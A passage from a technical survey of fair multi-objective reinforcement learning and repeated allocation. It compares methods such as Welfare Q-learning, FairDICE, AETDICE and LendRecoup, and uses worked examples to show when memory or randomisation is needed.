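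Even the convergence proof appears to have a gap. It assumes that the update always brings two different tables closer together, which is false when two actions are nearly tied. Consider an environment with one state, where the agent gives one unit to Ana or Ben at every step and $\gamma=0.9$. If the table settled on always giving to Ana, that future would be worth (10,0), with Ana's value first. Giving one unit to Ben first would be worth (9,1), which has higher Nash welfare, so the update would switch to it. The same happens with the names reversed, so the update changes every table. Repeating the full update ends in a cycle between futures worth about (5.3,4.7) and (4.7,5.3). A shrinking learning rate might still make the table settle between the two, but the proof doesn't show this.

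### How well does it do?

Fan and colleagues compared Welfare Q-learning with two simpler approaches, averaging results over 50 runs. One used fixed weights tuned to maximize Nash welfare. The other learned a separate policy for each person and switched between these policies at fixed intervals, which were also tuned.

In the taxi world, Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest average reward. Fixed weights had the highest average reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because no choice of weights led the taxi to serve every route. Switching every 227 steps came close to Welfare Q-learning, because serving one route for a while and then another works well there. Learning took longer as the number of routes grew. In the resource-gathering world, where gold, gems and swords appear and disappear at random, switching earned a similar average reward to Welfare Q-learning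 but lower Nash welfare, because an agent looking for one resource passes by others nearby.

These comparisons don't show how far Welfare Q-learning is from the optimum. Peng and colleagues later compared it with their planner in a similar taxi world, a 15 × 15 grid with runs of 100 steps. The table gives average Nash welfare. The last column is for a switching policy that, like the planner, uses a known model of the environment.

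| Passenger groups | Reward-Aware Value Iteration | Welfare Q-learning | Switching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0.00 |

The planner used a grid of width 1, far coarser than its guarantee requires, and still beat Welfare Q-learning under all five welfare functions tested. With four or five groups, Welfare Q-learning scored 0 on egalitarian welfare, while the planner averaged 1.7.

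Some of the planner's results can't be optimal, though. With two groups and a p-mean with $p=-10$, it scored 5.279 in every run, which is the score for giving one group five rides and the other six. Those rides have an egalitarian welfare of 5. But when the researchers set the planner to maximise egalitarian welfare, it scored only 3, less than the switching policy's 4.07. Rounding can't explain this if each ride is worth 1, as the scores suggest. Either the runs started from different positions or the program doesn't solve the recursion exactly.

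The environment is also deterministic, so some fixed schedule would do as well as any policy with memory. The table compares ways of searching for a good plan and doesn't measure the value of remembering rewards.

### Neural networks and fixed datasets

When a table of values would be too large, a neural network can estimate values for situations absent from its training data. Three recent projects use networks for fair objectives, but they optimise different criteria and give the policy different information. Siddique and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) train three versions of a network by trial and error. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns only from a fixed dataset of past decisions. AETDICE (Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends FairDICE to policies with memory.

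| Method | What it optimises | Does the policy see accumulated rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| F-MDQ (Siddique and colleagues) | Gini welfare of expected returns | No |
| FN-MDQ and FNS-MDQ (Siddique and colleagues) | Gini welfare of expected returns | Yes |
| FairDICE | Welfare of expected returns | No |
| AETDICE | Expected welfare, welfare of expected returns, or a combination | Yes |

The networks of Siddique and colleagues take the Gini weights as an input, so one network can serve users with different views of fairness. FNS-MDQ also chooses actions at random, with probabilities it learns. The researchers tested all three versions with five random seeds on three problems. In one, a manager balances the populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat. In another, an agent gathers gold, gems and stones on a 5 × 5 grid. In the third, an online shop chooses which of seven products to advertise.

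They report that in the species problem, FN-MDQ reached higher Gini welfare than F-MDQ, and FNS-MDQ did better than both. They also measured hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies offers better and more varied trade-offs. In resource gathering, it was 16.9 for F-MDQ, 20.4 for FN-MDQ and 24.4 for FNS-MDQ (in units of $10^5$). In advertising, all three scored between 10.4 and 10.7 (in units of $10^9$), with a spread of about 2.4, so the differences mean little. Hypervolume doesn't measure fairness, because a set can score well by including very unequal policies.

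The gain in resource gathering is also weak evidence that memory helps, because the ordinary state already includes how many of each resource the agent has collected. F-MDQ therefore has almost the same information as the versions with memory. Something else about those versions, such as how they train, may explain the improvement.

Siddique and colleagues also support the use of memory with a proposition, but it shows only that the best history-dependent policy is at least as good as the best stationary one, which is true for any objective. In their example, an agent has collected (10,0) and chooses between (0,10), which makes the totals equal, and (5,5). The designer needs to know the past rewards to see that (0,10) is better, but the policy doesn't need to remember them. Every run reaches this choice with the same (10,0), so a stationary policy can always choose (0,10).

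FairDICE and AETDICE learn from recorded decisions and can't test actions themselves, so they have to avoid plans for which there is little data. They estimate how much more or less often a good policy would make each recorded decision, with a penalty for departing too far from the data. They then train a policy to imitate the recorded decisions, giving more weight to those that a good policy would make more often.

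AETDICE maximises an objective of the form

$$G\bigl(\mathbb E\,[F(\text{return vector})]\bigr),$$

where $F$ applies to each run and $G$ to the averages. If $G$ is linear, this is expected welfare, and if $F$ is linear, it is the welfare of expected returns. Kim and colleagues can therefore train both kinds of policy with the same method and compare how they behave.

One experiment used a taxi world with two passenger groups and runs of 50 steps. Over 100 runs, the policy optimized for expected welfare consistently served both groups within a run. The policy optimized for the welfare of expected returns served only one group in each run, and that group varied between runs, so it was balanced only on average. In one case, both policies faced the same state at step 25 after three rides for the first group. The policy for expected welfare switched to the second group, while the other continued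 with the first. In a maze with three objectives, the policy for expected welfare had lower average returns but varied much less between runs.

The numerical comparison with FairDICE comes from a simulated four-legged robot whose two objectives are movement in two perpendicular directions. The utility function was convex, so it rewarded specialising in one direction instead of balancing the two. Measured by average utility per run, FairDICE scored 682, AETDICE set to maximise that average scored 1,067, and another memory-based method by the same researchers scored 1,251. A policy with fixed weights, all on the second direction, scored 1,221, almost as high as the best method. These results show that AETDICE can handle objectives that FairDICE wasn't designed for, but they provide little evidence about fairness.

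The large number of augmented states increases the data needed to learn from a fixed dataset. The theory behind AETDICE requires the data to include every action in every combination of state, accumulated rewards and time that a run can reach. If past decision-makers always favoured Ana, the data may show every shelf and every dessert, but never what happens after Ben has accumulated more reward than Ana. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by training on each record as if it had occurred at every possible time step, and suggest collecting some runs that start with rewards already accumulated. They acknowledge that the data requirement is still much more demanding than for a policy without memory.

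## Can randomisation or many repetitions replace memory?

Planning with accumulated rewards takes a lot of computation because the agent tries to make each run fair. If a designer instead applies the welfare function to expected returns, an agent that can randomise its actions often needs no memory. Whether that is the right standard is an ethical question.

In the gift problem, where chance decides who gets the first 4 units, an agent without memory can toss a coin to decide who gets the second 4. Each person then expects 2 units from each gift, so the expected returns are (4,4) and their egalitarian welfare is 4. An agent with memory reaches the same expected returns. But with the coin, in half of the runs one person gets both gifts and the other gets nothing.

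### Why frequencies are enough

Expected returns depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. With discounting, let

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

so that early actions count for more than late ones. The expected return vector is then

$$\mathbb E_\pi[G]=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbf r(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same frequencies therefore have the same expected returns. For any policy $\pi$, however much it remembers, we can construct a stationary policy with the same frequencies:

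$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\sum_b d_\pi(s,b)} .$$

In each state, $\bar\pi$ chooses at random, in the proportions in which $\pi$ chooses there overall.

To see why the frequencies match, let $x(s)=\sum_a d_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of visits to $s$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution over starting states. Every visit is either the start of a run or follows an earlier visit, so

$$x(s')=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}x(s)\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,s').$$

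The Markov assumption makes this true even when $\pi$ depends on history. The visits under $\bar\pi$ satisfy the same equation, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one solution. So $\bar\pi$ visits each state as often as $\pi$ does, and takes each action there as often as $\pi$ does.

Suppose the dessert shelf is always stocked, $\gamma=0.9$, and the assistant alternates between cake and tart, starting with cake. Over an infinite run, it buys a discounted total of 5.26 cakes and 4.74 tarts. A stationary assistant that buys cake with probability 0.526 each week has the same expected returns, (26.3,23.7).

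*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* uses this argument, adapted from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, to prove that some stationary randomised policy maximises the Gini welfare of expected discounted returns. The argument also works for Nash and egalitarian welfare. The best probabilities can depend on the starting state. This is one reason such a plan may not look optimal halfway through.

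The argument doesn't work for expected welfare, because it depends on which actions happen in the same run, and that can't be determined from frequencies alone. For example, giving both gifts to Ana or both to Ben, chosen at random, can produce the same frequencies as giving each of them one.

With a finite horizon, the agent also needs a clock. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding formula. If $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$ at step $t$, then the policy

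$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{q_t(s,a)}{\sum_b q_t(s,b)}$$

reproduces those probabilities at every step.

The robot taxi with three steps before it must recharge shows how a policy can gain from depending on the time step. Suppose it tosses a coin at the first step to choose between staying in neighbourhood A, which returns (3,0), and moving to B, which returns (0,2). Its expected returns are (1.5,1), and their Nash welfare is 1.22. The best stationary policy reaches only about 1.12, because a taxi that sometimes leaves A at the first step must be equally likely to leave at the second if it is still there. The plan "serve, drive, serve" has a welfare of 1. The welfare of expected returns is therefore highest under the coin-toss plan, which serves only one neighbourhood in any given run.

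### What if the agent may not toss coins?

A clinic may not want to choose treatments at random, and engineers may want a system that always does the same thing in the same situation. If the agent can't randomise, memory or a clock can matter even for expected returns. In the gift problem, a deterministic stationary agent gives the second gift to the same person in every run. If that person is Ana, the expected returns are (6,2), with an egalitarian welfare of 2 instead of 4. A deterministic agent that remembers the first gift can give the second to the other person. Since the first recipient is random, the second is too, and the expected returns are again (4,4).

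The same happens when nothing in the environment is random. The table shows the Nash welfare (the geometric mean) for the shelf that is always stocked, again with $\gamma=0.9$.

| Policy | Expected returns | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cake | (50,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always fruit salad | (20,20) | 20 | 20 |
| Alternate cake and tart | (26.3,23.7) | 24.97 | 24.97 |
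| Toss a coin every week | (25,25) | 25 | about 24.3 |
| Buy for whoever has had less | (25,25) | 25 | 25 |

The best deterministic stationary policy is to buy salad every week, which gives 20% less welfare than the coin. Buying for whoever has the lower discounted total does as well as the coin on average, and better within each run. Since nothing is random here, the assistant could also write this plan as a schedule and follow it with only a clock. In their 2013 survey, Roijers and colleagues credit D. J. White with showing in 1982 that deterministic policies can do better by using more than the current state.

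Siddique and colleagues also prove that randomised policies do at least as well as deterministic ones under Gini welfare. This is true by definition, because a deterministic policy is a randomised policy that puts all its probability on one action. The examples above show that randomised policies can do strictly better.

The experimental evidence is less clear. The 2020 paper on Gini welfare compares a deterministic method with two that learn randomised policies, averaging over 50 runs. The deterministic method did well at managing sea otters and abalone, but a randomised one did best at controlling traffic lights at a four-way junction. The methods also differ in how they learn. The deterministic one in effect optimises a lower bound on the intended objective, as the researchers acknowledge, so its weaker result on traffic lights may not be due to its lack of randomisation.

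### How many runs does the average need?

A fair average over infinitely many runs is little comfort to two people who take part in ten. Suppose Ana and Ben go through the gift problem $K$ times and care about their average returns over those runs. The objective is then

$$\mathbb E\left[W\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}G^{(k)}\right)\right],$$

where $G^{(k)}$ is the return vector of run $k$. With $K=1$ this is expected welfare, and as $K$ grows it approaches the welfare of expected returns. The table shows how an agent that tosses a coin for every second gift does. An agent with memory scores 4 on egalitarian welfare and 16 on the product, whatever the number of runs.

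| Runs | Egalitarian welfare | Product of returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 3.77 | 15.92 |
| 1,000 | 3.93 | 15.99 |

Under the product, the coin's loss after $K$ runs is exactly $8/K$, so it comes within 1% of the optimum after 50 runs. Under egalitarian welfare, it takes about 3,200 runs, because welfare falls in direct proportion to any gap between the two averages, and the typical gap shrinks only as $1/\sqrt K$.

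Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss for any objective that depends on how often the agent visits each state. This includes welfare functions, because returns are weighted sums of those frequencies. Take a policy that is optimal for infinitely many runs, and suppose only $K$ runs of $T$ steps count. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy loses at most

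$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2|S|\ln(4T/\delta)}{K}},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the objective can change as the frequencies change.

The bound shows that the loss vanishes as the number of runs grows, but it is too loose for a designer to use in choosing that number. With ten states, ten steps, $L=1$ and 95% confidence, the bound on the loss for a single run is about 460. The objective can't vary by more than 2 in that case, because the frequencies in a run add up to 1. The bound becomes informative only after about 53,000 runs.

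*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the gap between the two criteria for infinite discounted runs. The upper bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. If the objective is strongly curved, the gap is at least a positive constant times the variance of the frequencies between runs, divided by $K$. Under such an objective, any policy whose frequencies vary from run to run therefore has a nonzero gap.

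### When only one run counts

If there is only one run, there are no later runs to offset an unlucky outcome, so the agent needs memory again. A trading strategy, for example, is used in the real market only once. Mutti and colleagues had the single-run case in mind when they challenged the common assumption that stationary randomised policies are enough for objectives of this kind.

They compared the best policy for a single run with the best policy for infinitely many, using 1,000 simulated runs in each of three small problems. In one, the agent has six steps and should divide them evenly among three states, which would be a fairness problem if each state were a person to visit. The policy with memory divided its steps evenly in every run, while the policy for infinitely many runs chose at random in all three states, so some of its runs were uneven. In an investment problem with random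 outcomes, the policy with memory also did significantly better, because it could respond to earlier outcomes in the run.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that memory can also help in infinite discounted runs. In some problems, a clock-dependent policy is strictly better than every stationary one, and a history-dependent policy is strictly better than every clock-dependent one. Both results hold even when policies can be randomised.

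Their agent remembers the discounted number of times it has taken each action in each state. With this record, some deterministic policy is optimal for any finite horizon. Finding it is NP-hard, even for a smooth convex objective. (The totals needed for a welfare function are usually a much shorter list.)

The full planning table would be too large, so Santos and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which computes decisions only for situations that arise during the run. At each step, the agent simulates possible futures from its current state and record, concentrates on the more promising ones, and takes the action that looks best. It ignores everything after a horizon of $H$ steps, which adds at most $8L\gamma^H$ to its loss, or about $0.0002L$ when $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=100$.

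The researchers tested the planner with 4,000 simulations per step and ten runs for each setting. All scores in the table are costs, so lower is better.

| Task | Random actions | Best policy for infinitely many runs | Tree search with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit states evenly, small problem | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Visit states evenly, icy grid | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Imitate another policy, small problem | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
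| Imitate another policy, taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Keep the largest of three costs low | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

The last task is the closest to fair division. If each cost falls on a different person, the worst-off person bears the largest cost, so minimising that cost maximises egalitarian welfare. Planning for the single run lowers it by about 9%, a larger reduction than replacing random actions with the policy for infinitely many runs achieves.

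The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the two policies optimise different objectives and the best stationary or clock-dependent policy for a single run wasn't tested. Such a policy might achieve some of the gain without a record of the past.

### Can one very long run do the job of many?

If an assistant tosses a coin every week for years to choose between cakes and tarts, the two should roughly balance within a single run. Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference between one run and many fades when the horizon is infinite. Santos and colleagues show that whether it fades depends on how the agent adds up rewards and whether it can get stuck.

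With discounting, the gap remains no matter how long the run lasts, because the first few tosses keep a large share of the total weight. The standard deviation of Ana's share of the household's discounted return is 11.5 percentage points at $\gamma=0.9$, 3.5 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 1.1 at $\gamma=0.999$.

A designer can instead use the long-run average reward per step, which gives no extra weight to early steps. Santos and colleagues prove that the two criteria then agree for every stationary policy if the objective is continuous and bounded and the environment is *unichain*. An environment is unichain if, under any deterministic stationary policy, the agent ends up in the same group of states whatever random transitions occur, and keeps returning to each of them. Under a given policy, every long run then visits the states in the same proportions, so if the average over runs is fair, the average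 within each run is too.

Early events can prevent this. Suppose the household must sign a permanent contract in the first week, either with a bakery that sells only cake or with one that sells only tart. If the assistant tosses a coin to choose, the Nash welfare of the expected weekly rewards is 2.5, but every run has a welfare of 0, just as with a toss for a single cake. Adding more weeks changes neither figure. Santos and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gap in such cases. The bound depends on the variance of where the agent gets trapped. With two traps, this variance is largest when they are equally likely.

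Memory wouldn't help here either, because it can make up for bad luck only while the agent can still choose something different. If chance assigns the bakery, an assistant that remembers every cake still can't buy Ben a tart.

When Santos and colleagues added a small probability of moving from any state to any other, the gap disappeared in all their long-run average examples, but it did not disappear with discounting. In practice, the gap may take a very long time to close. If the household's contract has a 1% chance each week of switching to the other bakery, the long-run averages are equal, but there is about a 60% chance that the contract never switches in 50 weeks.

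The long-run average is also unaffected by anything that happens in a finite period. Ten years of cake for Ana don't change an average over an infinite future, so the assistant doesn't need to make up for them by giving Ben more cake later. This is one reason the two criteria agree.

### Switching has a cost

Even when the agent can always get from one place to another, a stationary policy may not reach the best long-run average. Suppose the robot taxi drives forever without recharging. If it serves a ride with probability $p$ at every step, wherever it is, each neighbourhood gets $p/2$ rides per step on average. Raising $p$ increases this average because the taxi spends less time driving between neighbourhoods, but at $p=1$ it never leaves A, and B gets no rides. Stationary policies can therefore come as close as we like to half a ride per step for each neighbourhood, but never reach it.

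A taxi that follows a schedule can make both neighbourhoods' averages approach one half. It serves one ride in A, drives to B and serves two, drives back to A and serves three, and so on, so driving takes up a shrinking share of its time.

*Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) studies this problem for any concave function of the average reward vector, in an environment the agent has to learn. Stationary policies are generally suboptimal if a policy can have several separate groups of states that the agent never leaves, as happens when the taxi never drives. Cheung's algorithm waits until a threshold is reached before updating its objectives, so that it switches often enough to balance the rewards but not so often that it wastes much time switching. Its average shortfall from the optimum shrinks to zero as it learns.

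The taxi is also a counterexample to part of the 2020 result on Gini welfare. The paper states that an optimal stationary policy exists for long-run average rewards as well as for discounted ones, and assumes only that the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run. The taxi meets that assumption, but no stationary policy is optimal for it. The practical loss is small, since $p=0.999$ gives each neighbourhood 0.4995 rides per step.

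The loss can be large if the taxi can drive from A to B but not back. With a clock, it can toss a coin at the first step to decide whether to leave A and then stay where it is, which gives expected averages of (0.5, 0.5). A stationary taxi with any chance of leaving A eventually ends up in B for good, and one with no chance of leaving stays in A, so the same neighbourhood's average is zero in every run. Santos and colleagues therefore allow clock-dependent policies in their problem definition for environments with several traps.

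Using a discount factor close to 1 doesn't reliably solve the long-run problem either. The 2020 paper bounds the resulting loss in Gini welfare, and this bound shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But it applies only if $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold that depends on how slowly the policies settle into their long-run behaviour, and those policies change with $\gamma$.

For the two-way taxi starting in A, the best stationary policy under discounting leaves A with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and never leaves B. At $\gamma=0.99$, both neighbourhoods have an expected discounted return of 49.75, which is almost ideal. But in the long run the taxi serves only B. With Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its long-run welfare is 0.3, although 0.5 is possible. The threshold is $1/(2-\gamma)$, which is above $\gamma$ for every $\gamma$ below 1, so the bound never applies to this taxi.

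In the traffic simulation, policies trained with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999 had very similar Gini scores. A traffic light can switch to another road within seconds, so there is little reason to favour one road now and another much later.

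## Should a repeated allocation be fair every round or only in total?

Per-period welfare needs no memory, but it can waste much of what people could have had. Suppose one divisible good arrives in each of two rounds. Ana values the first good at 9 and Ben values it at 1. For the second good, the values are the other way round. If the agent gives Ana a share $x$ of the first good, the product of the two people's gains in that round is

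$$9x\,(1-x),$$

which is largest at $x=\tfrac12$. The second round works the same way, so each person gets half of each good and the totals are (5,5). An agent that maximises the Nash welfare of the totals gives the whole first good to Ana and the whole second good to Ben, and the totals are (9,9).

The difference arises because Nash welfare ignores the scale of each person's rewards. When the agent considers each round separately, it therefore makes no difference that Ana values the first good nine times as much as the second, and the per-period rule splits every good equally. If $n$ people each value one of $n$ goods far more than the rest, equal splits give everyone little more than $1/n$ of what they could have had.

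Per-period egalitarian welfare does even worse here. To equalise the gains in the first round, the agent has to give 90% of the good to Ben, who hardly values it. Each person gains 0.9 in that round, and the totals after two rounds are (1.8, 1.8).

If each round brings a single indivisible good for either Ana or Ben, per-round Nash welfare gives the agent no guidance. One of them always gets nothing, so every choice scores 0, and the agent could give every good to Ana without lowering its score. If Nash welfare is calculated from each person's total instead, the agent has a reason to give Ben a good once Ana has one, because only that can raise the score above 0.

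### Lending and repaying

Organisations that share computers face this choice every few minutes. Suppose several teams pool their machines. Each team contributes a fixed number of units (its endowment), but the number it can use (its demand) varies from round to round.

The static max-min rule uses only the current round's allocations. It raises the lowest allocation as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on, but gives no team more than it asks for. The dynamic max-min rule does the same with running totals. The table applies both rules to an example from *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026), in which three teams each own one unit.

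| Team | Demand in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Total under the static rule | Total under the dynamic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 6 | 1 | 3 |

All three teams want six units overall. Team 3 lends its unit twice, but the static rule does not track past loans and gives every team one unit in the last round. The dynamic rule gives all three units in that round to team 3.

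Equalising totals can also leave a team worse off than if it had stayed out of the pool. Suppose two teams each own a machine that supplies one unit per round. In the first round, team A wants one unit and team B wants none. In the second round, each wants two. The dynamic rule brings both totals to 1.5 units, so team A gets only half a unit in the second round. With its own machine, it would have had two units in total. Team A has to compensate team B for the first round, even though A used only its own unit and B had no work.

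Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues (2018) showed in *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* that dynamic max-min rules can leave teams worse off than they would be alone, and that teams can gain by misreporting their demands. A team that asks for less now keeps its total low, which gives it priority later. Under the static rule, a team always does at least as well as it would alone and never gains by misreporting.

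Zahedi and Freeman propose that the agent should keep track of loans instead of totals. Their rule, LendRecoup, gives each team a credit balance that starts at 0. If team $i$ owns $e_i$ units and receives $a_{i,t}$ in round $t$, its balance changes by

$$c_{i,t+1}=c_{i,t}+e_i-a_{i,t}.$$

When demand exceeds supply, each team has a claim to its endowment plus its credits, or to nothing if that sum is negative. The rule first meets demands up to these claims. It then gives any remaining units to the teams with the lowest running totals relative to their endowments. (If the claims themselves exceed the supply, the rule divides the units in proportion to endowments, up to each claim.)

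In the three-team example, team 3 starts the last round with two credits and can claim all three units. In the two-team example, nobody used team B's idle machine, so team B earns no credit and each team gets one unit in the second round.

More generally, Zahedi and Freeman call a rule credit fair if it is consistent with such a ledger. Lenders must earn at least one credit for every unit that others needed from them, and the total number of credits must never grow. A team that isn't in debt must receive its endowment in every round in which it wants that much, and the rule can give a team in debt less only to recover what it has borrowed. Credit fairness therefore gives lenders a guarantee in every round, while the amount borrowers owe depends on earlier rounds.

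| Rule | Uses every unit someone wants | No team does worse than alone | Honest reports are always best | Credit fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every team keeps its own units | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Static max-min | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dynamic max-min | Yes | No | No | No |
| LendRecoup | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No rule that treats teams alike can have a "yes" in every column. Zahedi and Freeman prove this with an example that has three teams and five rounds. Team 1 wants one unit in the first round, two in the second and three in the fifth. If it reports this honestly, it receives 1, 1 and 2 units in those rounds. If it claims to need nothing in the first round, team 2 takes the unit and goes into debt. Team 1 then receives 1.5 units in the second round and 3 in the fifth, for a total of 4.5 instead of 4.

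A team can gain from such a lie only if it predicts what the others will want several rounds later. Under LendRecoup, no team can gain within the current round by lying, which may be enough when demand is hard to predict. For designers who need full honesty, Freeman and colleagues offer flexible lending, a mechanism under which honest reports are always best. It guarantees each team only 50% of what it would have alone, but in their simulations every team received at least 98%.

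A simpler compromise guarantees each team a fraction $\alpha$ of an equal share in every round, if it wants that much, and allocates the rest according to running totals. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) analyses a rule of this kind. In the three-team example, the totals are (3,3,3) at $\alpha=0$, (3.5,3.5,2) at $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and (4,4,1) at $\alpha=1$.

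Zahedi and Freeman simulated 50 teams over 500 rounds, with demands taken from Google's records of one of its computer clusters in 2011, and repeated the simulation 50 times. Under the dynamic rule, about 36% of the teams did worse than they would have alone, though the largest loss was only about 4%. No team did worse under the static rule or LendRecoup. The lowest utility relative to endowment was 8% of the highest under the static rule, 26% under LendRecoup and 40% under the dynamic rule. LendRecoup's loan repayments therefore reduced inequality relative to the static rule, without the losses that the dynamic rule caused by equalising totals.

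The simulation doesn't show which rule has the highest Nash welfare. The four rules tested had nearly identical scores, but each score is a ratio of two sums of logarithms, and that ratio changes with the unit of measurement.

### A scheduler with one number per user

Mobile-phone networks can pursue Nash welfare over users' total data with very little memory. Suppose a base station sends data to one user at a time, and the rate each user can receive changes with their signal. Proportional-fair scheduling divides the rate each user could receive now by the average rate they have received so far, and serves the user with the highest ratio. A user therefore gets priority when their signal is unusually good or when they have received little.

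Let $A_i$ be user $i$'s average and $r_i$ the rate they receive in the current slot, which is 0 if the station serves someone else. The station updates each average by

$$A_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)A_i+\beta r_i ,$$

where $\beta$ is a small constant. Maximising Nash welfare is equivalent to maximising $\sum_i\ln A_i$, which is how *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance Through Proportional Fairness* (2014) defines proportional fairness for shared resources. If the station serves user $j$, this sum changes by approximately

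$$\beta\sum_i\frac{r_i-A_i}{A_i}=\beta\left(\frac{r_j}{A_j}-n\right).$$

Serving the user with the highest ratio therefore increases the sum as much as possible in the current slot.

If the averages settle down, they do so at the Nash optimum. Suppose they settle at $A_1,\dots,A_n$. The rule then maximises $\sum_i r_i/A_i$ in every slot, and the long-run average of that sum is $\sum_i A_i/A_i=n$. Any other schedule, with averages $x_1,\dots,x_n$, can't have a higher value, so $\sum_i x_i/A_i\le n$. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so

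$$\left(\prod_i\frac{x_i}{A_i}\right)^{1/n}\le\frac1n\sum_i\frac{x_i}{A_i}\le1 ,$$

and no other schedule has a higher product of averages. This argument doesn't prove that the averages settle. If $\beta$ is large, they keep moving, because each transmission changes them noticeably.

For example, suppose Ana's phone can receive at a rate of 10 or 20 and Ben's at a rate of 1 or 2. Each rate is equally likely, and the two phones' signals vary independently. The table gives the long-run averages under four rules.

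| Rule | Ana | Ben | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the highest rate | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate | 7.5 | 0.75 | 2.37 |
| Proportional-fair scheduling | 8.75 | 0.875 | 2.77 |
| Maximise the lower average | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Alternation and proportional-fair scheduling both give each user half of the time. But the proportional-fair scheduler serves each user when that user's signal is good, so each receives about 17% more than under alternation. Maximising the lower of the two users' average rates takes away most of Ana's rate and raises Ben's only slightly.

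In the opening example, the same rule gives Ana the first good and Ben the second if their averages start equal. The totals are (9,9), even though the agent had no information about the second good when it gave away the first.

The rule stores one number per user, the same amount of memory that exact planning for Nash welfare needs. It avoids the huge planning table because serving Ana now doesn't affect anyone's signal later. The rule wouldn't work for the robot taxi, which would never leave neighbourhood A because the drive itself yields nothing.

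In *Fair and Efficient Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer study proportional fairness outside telecommunications, for groups that choose one alternative together each round. They analyse proportional fairness as one of two greedy algorithms for maximising the product of everyone's long-term utilities.

### Can an allocation be fair in both senses?

A household that divides the same chores every week might want each week's division to be acceptable, as well as the total. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) studies when this is possible. Its criteria are Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness, which requires that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

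If every round is envy-free and values are additive, the total is envy-free too, because the inequalities for the rounds add up. Efficient rounds, however, can add up to an inefficient total, even though an efficient total requires every round to be efficient. Suppose Ana values two items at 4 and 5, Ben values them at 3 and 9, and both items return in each of four rounds. If Ana takes both items in the first two rounds and Ben takes both in the last two, no single round could be better for one person without being worse for the other, and the totals are 18 for Ana and 24 for Ben. If Ana instead takes the first item in every round and the second item in one round, and Ben takes the rest, both are better off, with 21 for Ana and 27 for Ben.

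If the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people, they can make the total envy-free by starting with any division and passing their bundles to the next person after each round, so that everyone has each bundle equally often. It is harder to also achieve efficiency and keep each round fair. For single rounds, Igarashi and colleagues use envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), which means that any envy between two people disappears once we ignore one item from either bundle.

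| People and rounds | Always possible | Sometimes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 2 rounds | Envy-free and efficient in total, EF1 in each round | |
| 2 people, 4 or more rounds (an even number) | Envy-free in total and EF1 in each round | The same with efficiency in total |
| 3 or more people, a multiple of that number of rounds | Efficient in total, and everyone gets at least $1/n$ of the value they place on all items | Envy-free and efficient in total |

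Two people can't always have an allocation that is fair in every round, fair in total, and efficient. Suppose Ana values two items at 1 and 3, and Ben values them at 1 and 2. For each round to be EF1, each person must get one item. Over four such rounds, the total is envy-free only if each person receives each item twice, which gives Ana 8 and Ben 6. But if Ana takes the better item in three rounds and Ben takes both items in the fourth, Ana gets 9, Ben still gets 6, and neither envies the other's total. Ana's extra unit requires a round in which she gets nothing, and that round is not EF1.

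Igarashi and colleagues show that over an even number of rounds, two people can always have an envy-free and efficient total if each round only has to meet a slightly weaker condition. Under that condition, moving one item from one person to the other would remove any envy in the round.

### Fair at every point along the way

A fairness condition applied to each round separately ignores the past, so it may forbid an unequal round that would repair an earlier inequality. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Elkind, Lam and colleagues, 2024) instead uses temporal EF1, which requires that everything people have received so far satisfy EF1 after every round. The agent knows all future goods and their values, but must give away each good when it arrives.

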